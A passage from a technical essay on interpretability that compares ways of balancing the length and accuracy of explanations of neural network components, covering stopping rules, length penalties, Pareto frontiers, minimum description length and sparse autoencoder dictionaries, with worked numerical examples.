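A cap sets the same limit for every component, however many concepts it responds to. With a cap of ten, the search may add nine extra concepts to the explanation of a neuron that responds to only one, because each raises IoU slightly. For a neuron that responds to twenty, it has to leave out half of them.

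A word limit in the prompt has the same problem, and it applies before anyone has scored the label, so the explainer has to drop details without a score to guide it. The explainer may also exceed the limit, as it did in Zhang and Wang's test.

Some methods don't weigh length when choosing between explanations. Hayes and colleagues rank candidate programs by IoU alone, so a 200-line program would beat a two-line one if it scored slightly higher.

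### Stopping rules

A stopping rule lets the length vary between components. The method in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* builds its weighted list one concept at a time:

1. Fit weights for all the candidate concepts at once, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.
2. Take the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and try adding each one to the list, refitting the list's weights each time.
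3. Keep the best of the ten if it raises the correlation on validation images by more than 0.02.
4. Repeat until no concept passes or the list has ten concepts.

The penalty in the first step is almost exactly proportional to the sum of the sizes of the weights. It replaces a penalty on the number of concepts, which is much harder to optimise, but a longer explanation can have a smaller penalty. Two weights of 2.45 and 1.30 add up to 3.75, while ten weights of 0.3 add up to 3. Oikarinen and Weng found it hard to get stable lists of about five concepts from this penalty alone, so they added the other steps.

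The validation images aren't used to fit the weights, so a concept that fits the training images by luck will usually fail the test. But the rule tests only one concept at a time and permanently discards any that fail, so it misses pairs of concepts that help only in combination.

The stopping rule can be compared with Oikarinen and Weng's fixed lists, which contain the four or five concepts with the largest weights from the first step. The table shows average held-out correlations for ResNet-50.

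| Source of concept probabilities | How the length is set | Average concepts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset labels | Stopping rule | 4.37 | 0.292 |
| Dataset labels | Always four | 4.00 | 0.296 |
| Dataset labels | Always five | 5.00 | 0.314 |
| SigLIP | Stopping rule | 4.68 | 0.377 |
| SigLIP | Always four | 4.00 | 0.355 |
| SigLIP | Always five | 5.00 | 0.377 |

With dataset labels, using four concepts for every neuron gave shorter lists and a slightly higher correlation than the stopping rule. With SigLIP, the stopping rule matched the correlation of five concepts per neuron while using fewer. Choosing the length separately for each neuron had no clear advantage on average. Oikarinen and Weng still prefer it because it gives complicated neurons longer descriptions than simple ones. They say users can adjust the tolerance of 0.02 to get simpler or more complete explanations.

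### Priors on programs

A prior assigns a probability to each possible explanation before the data is seen. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) uses one to choose programs that explain sets of images rather than network components. In a typical task, six images follow a hidden rule and six don't, and the method searches for a program that separates the two groups.

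The method builds programs by applying grammar rules, each of which has a probability, and multiplies these to get the program's probability. If every rule had a probability of 1/10, a program built from four rules would have a probability of 1 in 10,000, and one built from six rules 1 in a million. Longer programs are therefore usually less probable, though the method also gives a higher probability to objects and actions that appear mainly in the images that follow the hidden rule.

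Wüst and colleagues limit program nesting to four or six levels, depending on the dataset. They rank programs by accuracy on the example images and use the prior only to break ties, so the prior can't stop the search from choosing a longer program that matches one more label, even if that label is wrong. On the one dataset where their method didn't get the best result, they found many labelling errors, and the programs had matched the wrong labels and then failed on new images.

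More data can justify a longer program. For the concept "carrying surfboard", one model given 20 images found a program that checks only whether somebody is holding something. Given 100 images, it found a more specific program that also includes walking and a surfboard.

A prior can do more than break ties if accuracy is also expressed as a probability, which gives the two a common unit.

### A price per concept

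The most direct way to trade length against accuracy is to subtract a price λ for each concept:

score = IoU − λ × (number of concepts).

For unit 106, the sports field neuron, the formulas from Mu and Andreas's search have an IoU of 0.05 with one concept, 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten. The table shows the scores at three penalty values.

| Concepts | IoU | Score at λ = 0.04 | Score at λ = 0.01 | Score at λ = 0.005 |
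|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | **0.010** | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.000 | **0.090** | 0.105 |
| 10 | 0.17 | −0.230 | 0.070 | **0.120** |

Each of the three formulas wins at one of these prices. To find the price at which the winner changes, set two scores equal. For one and three concepts,

0.05 − λ = 0.12 − 3λ, so λ = 0.07/2 = 0.035.

For three and ten concepts,

0.12 − 3λ = 0.17 − 10λ, so λ = 0.05/7 ≈ 0.007.

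An explanation with one concept scores highest when the penalty per concept is above 0.035, one with three concepts when it is between 0.007 and 0.035, and one with ten when it is below 0.007. Above 0.05, even "bullring" scores less than zero, so giving no explanation would be better. Because the IoUs are rounded to two decimal places, the true value of the 0.035 threshold could be from 0.03 to 0.04, and that of the 0.007 threshold from about 0.006 to 0.009.

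A penalty per concept lets explanation length vary between neurons, as a stopping rule does. With a penalty of 0.005 per concept, unit 106 gets ten concepts. But across the layer, going from one concept to ten raised the mean IoU by 0.04, or about 0.0044 per extra concept, so with the same penalty the average neuron would score higher with one concept than with ten.

Any penalty per concept also limits how long a winning formula can be. IoU can't exceed 1, so a formula with k concepts scores at most 1 − λk. With λ = 0.01, a formula can beat the 0.04 that "bullring" scores only if it has fewer than 96 concepts.

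This method's weakness is that IoU and concepts have no common unit. A penalty of 0.01 per concept means that one more concept must raise IoU by 0.01 to be worth adding, and no experiment can show whether that is the right amount. The penalty also loses its meaning if the researcher measures accuracy differently. By the conversion used earlier, the three formulas get about 0.10, 0.21 and 0.29 of their pixels right. If these shares replace IoU, the same penalty gives scores of 0.09, 0.18 and 0.19, and the ten-concept formula wins instead of the three-concept one, even though the formulas and the neuron are the same.

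### The Pareto frontier

An explanation is on the Pareto frontier if no other explanation is shorter without being less accurate, or more accurate without being longer. All three formulas for unit 106 are on the frontier when compared only with each other. A hypothetical five-concept formula with an IoU of 0.11 would not be, because the three-concept formula is shorter and more accurate.

A researcher who publishes the frontier doesn't have to decide how heavily to penalize length. Readers can see that two more concepts raise IoU by 0.07 and another seven raise it by 0.05, and choose a length themselves. The frontier keeps the same formulas if we replace IoU with any measure that ranks them in the same order, such as the share of pixels they get right. It can change if the ranking changes, or if we count length in characters instead of concepts.

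The frontier can include explanations that no penalty per concept would select. Suppose the five-concept formula had an IoU of 0.13. It would be on the frontier, since it is more accurate than the three-concept formula and shorter than the ten-concept one. But it would score higher than the three-concept formula only if the penalty were below 0.005 per concept, and higher than the ten-concept formula only if the penalty were above 0.008. No penalty meets both conditions, although a cap of five concepts would select the formula.

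In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) studied the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in predictive models such as linear models and decision trees. Each model m has an error c(m) and an interpretability loss L(m), which is higher for models that are harder to understand. They look for the model with the lowest c(m) among those with L(m) ≤ ℓ. Solving this for every value of ℓ gives the frontier, which shows the lowest error possible at each limit on interpretability loss. They also minimise a weighted sum of c(m) and L(m), with the trade-off set by a weight λ, and point out that this can miss parts of the frontier.

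The simplest version of L counts the steps needed to build the model, such as adding a coefficient. Bersimas and colleagues argue that this is incomplete, because people read a model step by step and the partial models should make sense too. They therefore add up the errors along the way:

L = γ c(m₁) + γ² c(m₂) + … ,

where m₁ is the model after one step, m₂ after two, and so on. A small γ gives more weight to the early steps.

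In their example, two-step models predict a child's age from height and weight. One model has an error of 1.13 after the first step and 0.25 after the second. Another, which makes the best possible choice at each step, has errors of 0.42 and 0.39. With γ = 1, the second model has the lower loss (0.81 against 1.38). With γ = 10, the first does (36.3 against 43.2). The researcher therefore has to choose both γ and λ in the formula.

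They chose λ by looking at the curve. For a model of school test scores in California, they picked a point that gave an accurate model before the returns diminished. Four steps reduced the error from 0.122 to 0.097, close to the minimum of 0.095. The first step left the error unchanged to three decimal places, but it prepared for later steps that reduced it. A rule that rejected any step without an immediate gain would have ruled out this path.

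Recent work still uses thresholds and separate comparisons more than full frontiers. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation of a network as a model that approximates it closely and has a complexity below a threshold κ. LIME, a 2016 method for explaining single predictions, instead adds a complexity penalty to the error. When both error and complexity have thresholds, there may be no explanation at all. For unit 106, for example, no formula in the table has both at most three concepts and an IoU within 0.02 of the best.

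*Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study that uses crowdsourcing to evaluate explanations of neurons, compares single-concept and multi-concept methods separately "for fairness". Weighted lists did best overall in both groups. The split is a very coarse version of a frontier between explanation length and accuracy, because two-concept explanations are still compared directly with ten-concept ones.

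Computing a frontier takes more work, since the researcher needs explanations at several lengths. The frontier should also be based on held-out scores, because scores on the search data rise steadily with length and would put nearly every length on the frontier.

### Short explanations that work as codes

Penalising length can produce short explanations that predict well for the wrong reason. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that explain a prediction by selecting a few features of the input, such as pixels. One network, the selector, receives the whole input and chooses the features. Another, the predictor, predicts the answer from those features alone. Researchers train the two together, with either a penalty for each selected feature or a limit on the number.

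With a limit of one pixel per image, a method called L2X identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy. One pixel can't contain that much information about a digit. The selector was recognising the digit from the whole image, then encoding it in the position of the pixel it passed to the predictor.

Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as possible answers, the best solution under a penalty that rises with the number of selected features selects at most one feature per input.

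The penalty can also remove features that determine which other features matter. In one medical example, a blood test for heart injury indicates whether heart imaging or a chest X-ray will better predict a patient's risk of death. The selector could choose the right scan each time and never select the blood test, even though the test matters for every patient.

Their remedy is to test the selected features with a separate model that was trained on randomly chosen features and so had no chance to learn a code. Labels are less prone to this problem because the judge usually isn't trained together with the explainer. Oikarinen and Weng still recommend using different models to write and simulate explanations, partly because a model that did both could use a code that people can't interpret. The risk would be greater if an explainer and a judge were trained together under a strict word limit.

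### Choosing the price for a use

The best defence of setting the penalty by judgement is that the right length depends on what the explanation is for. If reading a concept takes one second, seven extra concepts per neuron would add about an hour of reading for the 512 neurons in Mu and Andreas's layer, and about 600 hours for the 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2. Someone searching all of GPT-2 for a few interesting neurons should set a high penalty and read longer explanations only for those neurons. Someone who wants to predict how one neuron will respond to an unusual photograph should set a low one.

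Mu and Andreas's results also support this, since long formulas were better for predicting the image network's accuracy and short ones for finding the language network's shortcuts.

Bersimas and colleagues suggest a way to build the use into the calculation. If a reader stops after k steps with probability pₖ, the best sequence is the one with the lowest expected error. Suppose a reader of the formula for unit 106 stops after one concept half the time, after three 30% of the time, and after ten 20% of the time. The expected IoU is

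0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.095.

A hypothetical alternative with IoUs of 0.03, 0.13 and 0.19 would average 0.092, which would be worse for this reader but better for anyone who always reads all ten concepts.

This defence works for a person deciding what to read, but it is less convincing when researchers compare methods. If three teams had each proposed one of the formulas for unit 106, each could choose a length penalty under which its own formula scored best. They could avoid this by agreeing on the penalty before seeing the scores, or by publishing results at several lengths.

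## Bits spent on an explanation and bits it saves

A penalty per concept is hard to justify because IoU and concepts have no common unit. The minimum description length (MDL) principle measures an explanation's length and its errors in the same unit, bits, so a researcher can add them up. It prefers the explanation H of some data D that has the smallest total

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to send the explanation and L(D | H) is the number needed to send the data to someone who already has the explanation. A message of this form is a two-part code, with the explanation first and then whatever it failed to predict.

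Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978, according to the survey *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020). Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that anyone who finds a regularity in data can use it to describe the data with fewer symbols, so the amount of compression measures how much they have learned. Ideally, L(H), the number of bits needed to describe a hypothesis, would be its Kolmogorov complexity, but nobody can compute that, so researchers use a more limited code.

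To apply this to a component, suppose a sender and a receiver have the same texts, but only the sender knows the component's activations. The sender can transmit the activations directly, or send a label and then correct the errors in the activations it predicts. The label is worth sending if it and the corrections take fewer bits than the activations alone.

### The cost of a component that is on or off

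A good code uses short codewords for likely events and long ones for unlikely events. An event with probability p gets a codeword of −log₂ p bits, ignoring rounding. Grünwald explains that a code with these lengths exists for any set of probabilities, and that no other code is shorter on average if the probabilities are right.

Suppose a component fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens. Each firing token has a probability of 0.01 and costs 6.64 bits, and each silent token has a probability of 0.99 and costs 0.0145 bits. The whole record costs 100 × 6.64 + 9,900 × 0.0145, or about 808 bits. The average cost per token is the component's entropy,

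H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0.081 bits here. Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, for a component that fires half the time. It is zero for a component that always fires or never does, since there is nothing to send.

Now suppose the receiver gives a label to a judge, who marks the tokens on which the component should fire. The component will usually fire at a high rate on the marked tokens and a low rate on the others, and the sender can use a separate code for each group. If the component fires on k of n tokens, and the judge marks m tokens of which a are active, the label saves

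nH(k/n) − [mH(a/m) + (n − m)H((k − a)/(n − m))]

bits. Dividing by n gives the mutual information between the component and the judge's marks, which is the average number of bits that knowing one saves in describing the other. It is zero if the component fires at the same rate in both groups, and it is never negative.

The table compares two invented labels for this component, at an assumed price of 10 bits a word.

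| | No label | 5-word label | 40-word label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens marked | none | 200 | 110 |
| Marked tokens that are active | none | 80 | 95 |
| Bits for marked tokens | 0 | 194 | 63 |
| Bits for unmarked tokens | 808 | 208 | 62 |
| Bits for the words | 0 | 50 | 400 |
| Total bits | 808 | 452 | 525 |

The short label saves 406 bits and takes 50 to write, for a net saving of 356. The long label saves 683 bits and takes 400 to write, for a net saving of 283, so the short label is better by MDL. The long label is much better by IoU (0.83 against 0.36). The component fires so rarely that a label can save at most 808 bits over 10,000 tokens, and writing the long label takes about half that many.

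The receiver also needs to know the firing rates to decode the message. Sending a count of active tokens for each group, instead of one count for all tokens, would take about 8 more bits with the short label and 7 more with the long one, too few to affect the result.

### The words are paid for once

A label takes the same number of bits to encode however many tokens it describes, but the bits it saves add up with every token. In the example, the long label takes 350 more bits to encode than the short one and saves 0.028 more bits per token. If these rates hold on further text, the long label gives a lower total beyond about 12,700 tokens.

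| Tokens | Total with no label | Total with 5-word label | Total with 40-word label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **81** | 90 | 413 |
| 10,000 | 808 | **452** | 525 |
| 100,000 | 8,079 | 4,067 | **1,652** |
| 10 million | 807,900 | 401,800 | **125,600** |

Below about 1,200 tokens, sending no label takes the fewest bits. At 10 million tokens, the number over which Paulo and colleagues recorded SAE activations, the words in both labels take almost no bits by comparison.

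The 40-word label still leaves about 125,000 bits unexplained at that size. A label that predicted every token perfectly could be 12,500 words longer and still have a lower total. Few people would read a label that long for one component, let alone for thousands. With enough data, MDL favors any extra length that keeps improving predictions on new text, even if the label becomes too long for a person to read.

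The explanation with the lowest total may not even be in words. If the component's firing depended only on the current token, a table with one yes-or-no bit for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would predict it perfectly. With 10,000 tokens of data, the table would be far longer than the activations themselves, which take 808 bits to send directly. With 10 million tokens, the table would have a lower total than either label. It would also have a lower total than a short label that stated the pattern, if correcting that label's errors took more than about 50,000 bits.

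Grünwald points out that the explanation MDL selects can become more complex as data accumulates. In his example, the data follow the curve y = eˣ plus noise, and the candidate explanations are polynomials. No polynomial matches the curve exactly, so MDL chooses higher degrees as the number of points grows. He considers this sensible because a complex polynomial predicts badly when fitted to a few points but can be trusted when fitted to many. He describes the preference for simplicity as a strategy for small samples and rejects the idea that simple explanations are more likely to be true.

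MDL therefore guards well against overfitting but poorly against unreadable explanations. It also doesn't remove the arbitrary choice of λ, the weight in a penalty per concept. At 10 bits a word, each word has to save 10/n bits per token, where n is the number of tokens. That is 0.001 bits with 10,000 tokens and a millionth of a bit with 10 million. The number of tokens therefore sets the strength of the penalty, as λ would, and it usually reflects how much computing the researcher had available. If n instead counts all the text the network will ever process, the penalty for length practically disappears.

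Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey make the same point about SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), where the sender transmits the dictionary only once. A related proposal, surprise accounting, adds the same two bit counts for mathematical arguments about a network.

### The price of a word

Choosing one word from 1,024 equally likely ones takes ten bits. At 10,000 tokens, the long label saves 277 more bits than the short one but has 35 more words, so it is better overall only if each extra word takes less than about 7.9 bits. At ten bits per word, the short label is better.

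A language model can supply a less arbitrary price. It assigns a probability to each token of a text given the tokens before it, and *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) turns these probabilities into a length:

L(x | c) = −Σ log₂ p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where x is the text, xₜ is its t-th token and c is any context that the sender and receiver already share. A standard compression method can turn the same probabilities into an actual string of bits of about this length.

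Predictable words take few bits under this code. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a model assigns "Cosmic" a probability of 1/4,096 as the first word of a label, then "Microwave" 1/4 and "Background" 31/32. The three words take 12, 2 and 0.05 bits, or about 14 in total instead of 30. Padding such as "in various contexts" would also take few bits if the model expects it, but a person still has to read it, so the bit count can understate a label's reading time.

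The number of bits an explanation takes depends on the model, and *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026), which uses code lengths to detect plagiarism, stresses that its lengths are relative to one fixed model. The choice of code can also greatly change the length of even a very small explanation. The thesis *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* describes a tiny grammar that takes 272 bits as plain text. Under a code designed for grammars, its first three rules take 12, 12 and 15 bits, although the list of words must still be encoded as text.

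Grünwald says the main weakness of the two-part code is that there are many ways to code the explanation, but only one reasonable way to code the data once the explanation is fixed. With enough data, any code for explanations will do as long as it doesn't change with the sample size, but this doesn't help a researcher with a small sample. In the example, the long label gives the shorter total code at 100,000 tokens if each word in the label takes no more than 79 bits. At 10,000 tokens, the result depends on the number of bits per word.

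Later versions of MDL replace the number of bits needed to write out an explanation with a measure of flexibility, roughly the number of distinguishable patterns that a family of explanations can fit. These versions work for families of formulas with adjustable numbers and certain technical properties, which labels written in English don't have. A rough equivalent for labels would be to shuffle a component's activations, have the explainer write 5-word and 40-word labels for the shuffled data, and measure how many bits the labels appear to save on it.

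### What a shared vocabulary hides

The length of a label in bits excludes everything the sender and receiver already share. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* lists the language model, its tokenizer and the formatting rules as part of the agreed protocol. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits, and none of these count towards the label's length.

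Leaving the language model's bits out of an explanation's length is harmless when a researcher compares two labels, because both rely on the same model and its bits cancel. It matters when the researcher compares a label with a table or a short program, which can be used without a language model.

Adding "vertical rails" to Mu and Andreas's list of concepts would shorten one formula, and a researcher could shorten the explanation of any component in the same way by inventing a word that means "exactly these 100 tokens". The label would then be one word long and save all 808 bits. To prevent this, the sender and receiver have to fix their vocabulary before anyone looks at the activations, or count the bits needed to define each new word as part of the explanation's length.

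The bit count also leaves out the judge's abilities. *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) treats an explanation of a classifier's decision as a message from an explainer to a "layperson", and scores it by how often the layperson can recover the decision from the message. The layperson is deliberately a simple model, because a more powerful one "could potentially do well even with bad explanations". Using a simple judge for labels would have a drawback, though, since a weak judge can't make use of detail.

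### Activations that vary in size

Sending the size of each activation takes extra bits, and the number depends on the precision. For SAEs, Ayonrinde and colleagues assume 7 bits for each activation above zero. At that precision, the sizes of the 100 firing activations in the example would take another 700 bits, nearly as many as recording which tokens they are on. At 3 bits each, they would take 300.

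If the labels describe only when the component fires, sending the activation sizes adds the same number of bits to every total, so the comparison doesn't change. A label that also describes strength can save some of these bits. Suppose half of the activations fall in the upper half of the range, and adding "strongest for floods, weak for drizzle" lets the receiver tell which half each activation is in. The phrase saves 1 bit for each of the 100 firing tokens in 10,000, or 100 bits in total, and its six words add 60 bits to the label.

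Paulo and colleagues note that SAE features fire so rarely that a predictor could capture most of a feature's variance by outputting either zero or the feature's average nonzero activation. By this measure, the on/off version of the sum loses little for SAE features but more for neurons, whose activations are rarely exactly zero.

For components like these, the saving follows from the correlation r between predicted and real activations. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, a label saves

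½ log₂(1/(1 − r²))

bits per activation, and the precision cancels out. A correlation of 0.8 saves 0.74 bits, and one of 0.38 saves only 0.11.

In Oikarinen and Weng's weighted lists, going from four concepts to five raised the average correlation in ResNet-50 from 0.355 to 0.377, which saves roughly 0.013 bits per image. Specifying the fifth concept from 8,438 candidates takes 13 bits. Its weight takes about 5 more, by the rule in Grünwald's tutorial that a parameter fitted to n data points needs about ½ log₂ n bits. The fifth concept therefore saves more bits than it uses after about 1,400 images. The real figure would vary a lot between neurons, and the calculation assumes normally distributed errors, which is probably wrong. Still, the result suggests that even a tiny gain in correlation justifies an extra concept on an image dataset of ordinary size.

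### Few published scores are in bits

Very few papers score explanations of components in bits, and none of the standard scores uses them. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* describes simulation, detection and fuzzing as the main automated tests. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) fits many popular scores, including IoU and correlation, into one framework. Related work uses bits more often. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses code lengths to evaluate probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property in a network's activations.

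Some papers measure information about single components without scoring a written label:

- *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) computes the mutual information between each neuron's activations and a yes-or-no concept, then finds the share of neurons that do at least as well. The score is the surprisal of that share, so the best of 1,024 neurons would get 10 bits. These bits measure how unusual the neuron is, not how much the concept saves.
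- *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) measures how much an SAE feature's firing reveals about which of two datasets a text came from. With two equally likely datasets, the answer can't exceed 1 bit.
- A method described in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains a feature with the set of words that has the highest mutual information with it. It uses information to choose the explanation.

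MILAN, which chooses descriptions of neurons in image networks, may be the closest method to MDL for written labels. By Bayes' rule, its PMI term, log p(d | E) − log p(d), equals log p(E | d) − log p(E), which is the number of bits the description d saves on the images E. MILAN's weighted score is this saving minus 80% of the description's own length, −log p(d). MDL would subtract the full length. In the earlier example of the neuron that responds to text on screens, that would change the choice from "text on screens" to "text", because the extra words don't save enough bits on a single set of images to make up for their length. But MILAN's probabilities come from models of how people describe images, so we can learn little from these bits about how well the description predicts activations.

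A score in bits would be easy to add to existing tests. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), the simulator gives a probability for each activation level from 0 to 10, and the researchers keep only the average level. Adding up −log₂ of the probability the simulator gave to each real level would give L(D | H). The simulator processed all 11,590 sequences in just over two hours on one graphics processor.

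The main difficulty is that code lengths penalize overconfidence much more than correlation does. Suppose a simulator with the 5-word label gave each of the 200 marked tokens a 99% probability of firing, when the component fires on only 40% of them. Encoding those tokens would take about 798 bits instead of 194, and the label would look worse than no label. A researcher can avoid this by replacing the simulator's probabilities with firing rates measured on separate data.

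### Mutual information for text explanations

*Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2023) proposes using mutual information to score written explanations of a model's predictions, not of its components. It defines two scores for an explanation E of a prediction Y made from an input X. Relevance, I(X; E), is the information E carries about the input, and informativeness, I(Y; E), is the information E carries about the prediction.

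Zhu and Rudzicz tested the relevance and informativeness scores on pairs of sentences in which the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Some explanations were words that people had picked out of the sentences, and the others were free text that ChatGPT wrote to complete the phrase "The label is … because". To estimate relevance, they converted the inputs and explanations to embeddings and trained a small model to match each explanation to its input within a batch of N input-explanation pairs. The estimate is log N minus the model's average loss. To estimate informativeness, they measured how much better a model predicts the label with the explanation than with random noise.

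Explanations that shared words or meaning with the input had higher relevance. Free-text explanations that carried more information about the input seemed to carry slightly less about the answer. Explanations made of picked-out words showed no such trade-off.

Both estimates have limits that would also apply to components. The relevance estimate can't exceed log N, which is 6 bits for a batch of 64. Informativeness can't exceed 1.58 bits when there are three possible answers, and an explanation that merely states the answer would reach that maximum. This is a real risk because ChatGPT had the answer in its prompt. Zhu and Rudzicz mention an earlier method, REV, that compares each explanation with a vacuous one instead of with noise, so restating the answer should not raise the score.

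Neither score penalizes length. An explanation that copied the whole input would get the highest possible relevance. For a component, the counterpart of informativeness is the mutual information between its firing and the judge's marks. In the worked example, this is 0.041 bits per token for the 5-word label and 0.068 for the 40-word one. By that measure the long label is better at any amount of data, because the measure leaves out the 350 extra bits needed to state it.

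*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) similarly warns that a description of a whole model's behaviour can have very high mutual information with the model's output without helping to explain the model. The paper recommends looking for descriptions that also reveal predictable regularities, and cites MDL as a way to favour simple ones.

### When English is the code

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) encode a model's activations as English text. One model, the verbalizer, turns the activations at a single token into a short passage, and another, the reconstructor, turns the passage back into activations. The two are trained to make the reconstruction close to the original. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) report that NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models recover about 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

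An NLA writes a new passage for every list of activations it describes, so the number of bits spent on words grows with the data, unlike the number spent on a label. The training objective doesn't count the words, but it penalizes the verbalizer when its choice of words drifts from how it wrote before this stage of training. This penalty resembles the number of bits needed to encode the text using a language model, except that fluent text in the original style adds nothing to it, however long the text is. Without the penalty, the two models could settle on a code that people can't read.

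Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction proves only that the text contains enough information to identify the activations. A sentence can identify the activations and still be wrong about what they do in the network. Similarly, a label can save many bits by describing something that tends to occur when the component fires, yet be wrong about what the component does.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that a verbalizer could satisfy the objective by repeating the source text word for word. They also found signs that training on reconstruction alone can make explanations less useful. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested whether the explanations included things an auditor might want to know. Every test score improved in the first 100 rounds of training. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept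 improving, but the explanations became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem the model was solving, or to reveal the period when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may have replaced details useful to an auditor with details more useful for reconstruction.

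## Sparsity and description length in learned dictionaries

Researchers can also use bits to decide which components to explain. Someone training an SAE has to choose how many features it should have and how many should be active at once, and different choices produce different features to label. Many researchers treat a low L0 as a sign of interpretable features, because human ratings are too slow and expensive to use during training.

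An SAE usually needs a larger dictionary to reconstruct the activations equally well with fewer active features. Minimising L0 alone therefore favours ever larger dictionaries, up to a lookup table with one feature for every input, the useless extreme that Erik described in his exchange with Sharkey. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead propose choosing the SAE that describes the activations in the fewest bits at a fixed level of error.

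### An SAE as a code

An SAE can serve as a two-part code for a network's activations if a small error is acceptable. The sender transmits the dictionary once, then lists the active features and their strengths for each token. The receiver adds up the matching directions, scaled by those strengths, to approximate the activations.

Naming one feature out of D takes log₂ D bits. If the size of each activation takes B bits, a token takes at most about

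L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits. A lower L0 shortens the message, and a larger dictionary lengthens it. With 25,000 features, naming one takes 14.6 bits. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit for every active feature, which comes to 65 bits per token if 65 features are active. At 7 bits for each size, the larger SAE gives a shorter message only if it works equally well with about 62 active features.

### The GPT-2 calculation and its correction

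Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the formula with SAEs for one layer of the smallest GPT-2, whose activations are lists of 768 numbers, again at 7 bits per number.

| Code | Active features | Dictionary size | Published bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The raw activations | 768 numbers | none | 5,376 |
| One feature for every possible input | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 |

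The last figure is wrong. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and the texts are 128 tokens long, so naming one possible text takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 1,999 bits. Adding 7 bits for the activation's size gives 2,006. When a reader of an online version of the paper got 1,999 and asked about the difference, the reply was that Ayonrinde and colleagues had multiplied 1,999 by 7 to allow for the bits in the activation's size. But their formula adds B to log₂ D, because the sender gives the feature's name and size only once. The reply also noted correctly that 1,999 bits would still be more than the SAE's 1,405.

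The correction reduces the SAE's advantage over the lookup table from a factor of 10 to 1.4. It also makes the lookup table much shorter than the raw activations, whereas in the published figures it was much longer.

A more serious problem is that the paper describes this dictionary as having a row for each activation in the dataset, but the calculation assumes a row for every possible text. With 10 million tokens and one row per token, identifying a row takes 23 bits, and the formula gives only 30 bits per token. By that count, the lookup table easily beats the SAE.

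The formula gives this result because it omits the dictionary, which Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out because the sender transmits it only once. Each row of a dictionary holds 768 numbers, so at 7 bits per number it takes 5,376 bits, the same as one token's raw activations. The next table spreads the dictionary's bits over 10 million tokens.

| Code | Bits per token for active features | Bits per token for the dictionary | Total |
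|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary SAE | 1,405 | 13 | 1,418 |
| The raw activations | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |
| One feature for each token in the data | 30 | 5,376 | 5,406 |

Leaving out the dictionary makes almost no difference for the SAE, which saves enough bits to offset its dictionary after about 34,000 tokens. It matters a great deal for the lookup table, because that dictionary grows with the data. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) penalizes dictionary size during training, so that each entry has to be useful enough to justify including it. The method that Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend instead measures error on held-out data, where a table of stored activations would do badly.

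The comparison with raw activations is also weak because, as the paper acknowledges, the SAE loses 7% of their variance while the other two codes lose nothing. If the 768 numbers were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the best possible code with the same error would take ½ log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 1.9 bits per number, or about 1,470 bits per token. Real activations are correlated, which would make the best code shorter.

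The SAE's 1,405 bits are also more than it needs, because the formula includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the active features. Ignoring the order would reduce the figure to about 1,110, even if all features were equally common. So we can't tell from these numbers whether the SAE compresses GPT-2's activations better than an efficient code that rounds them coarsely. An SAE of ordinary size still gives a shorter description than a lookup table when the count includes the dictionary, and sparsity and dictionary size still have opposite effects on the length.

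### Understanding features one at a time

The shortest code may be impossible to read. A compressed file is short, but its individual bytes mean nothing on their own. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, which means that an explanation of several features together is approximately the sum of the explanations of each one:

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

In their example, "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" add up to a big blue bouncy ball. "Fake" and "diamond" don't add up in the same way, since a fake diamond isn't a diamond. If features changed each other's meaning, nobody could learn what every pair means, because a dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs.

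An ordinary SAE satisfies the condition because its decoder adds up one direction per active feature. A more complicated decoder might compress the activations further, but a reader could no longer interpret one feature without knowing which others were active. The condition concerns only how the SAE reconstructs the activations, so later layers of the network could still respond to a combination of features in a way that no single feature would suggest.

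Under independent additivity, the sender encodes each feature separately, so the total bit count is the sum of the features' entropies, even if two features often fire together and a joint code would be shorter.

### Three kinds of dictionary for handwritten digits

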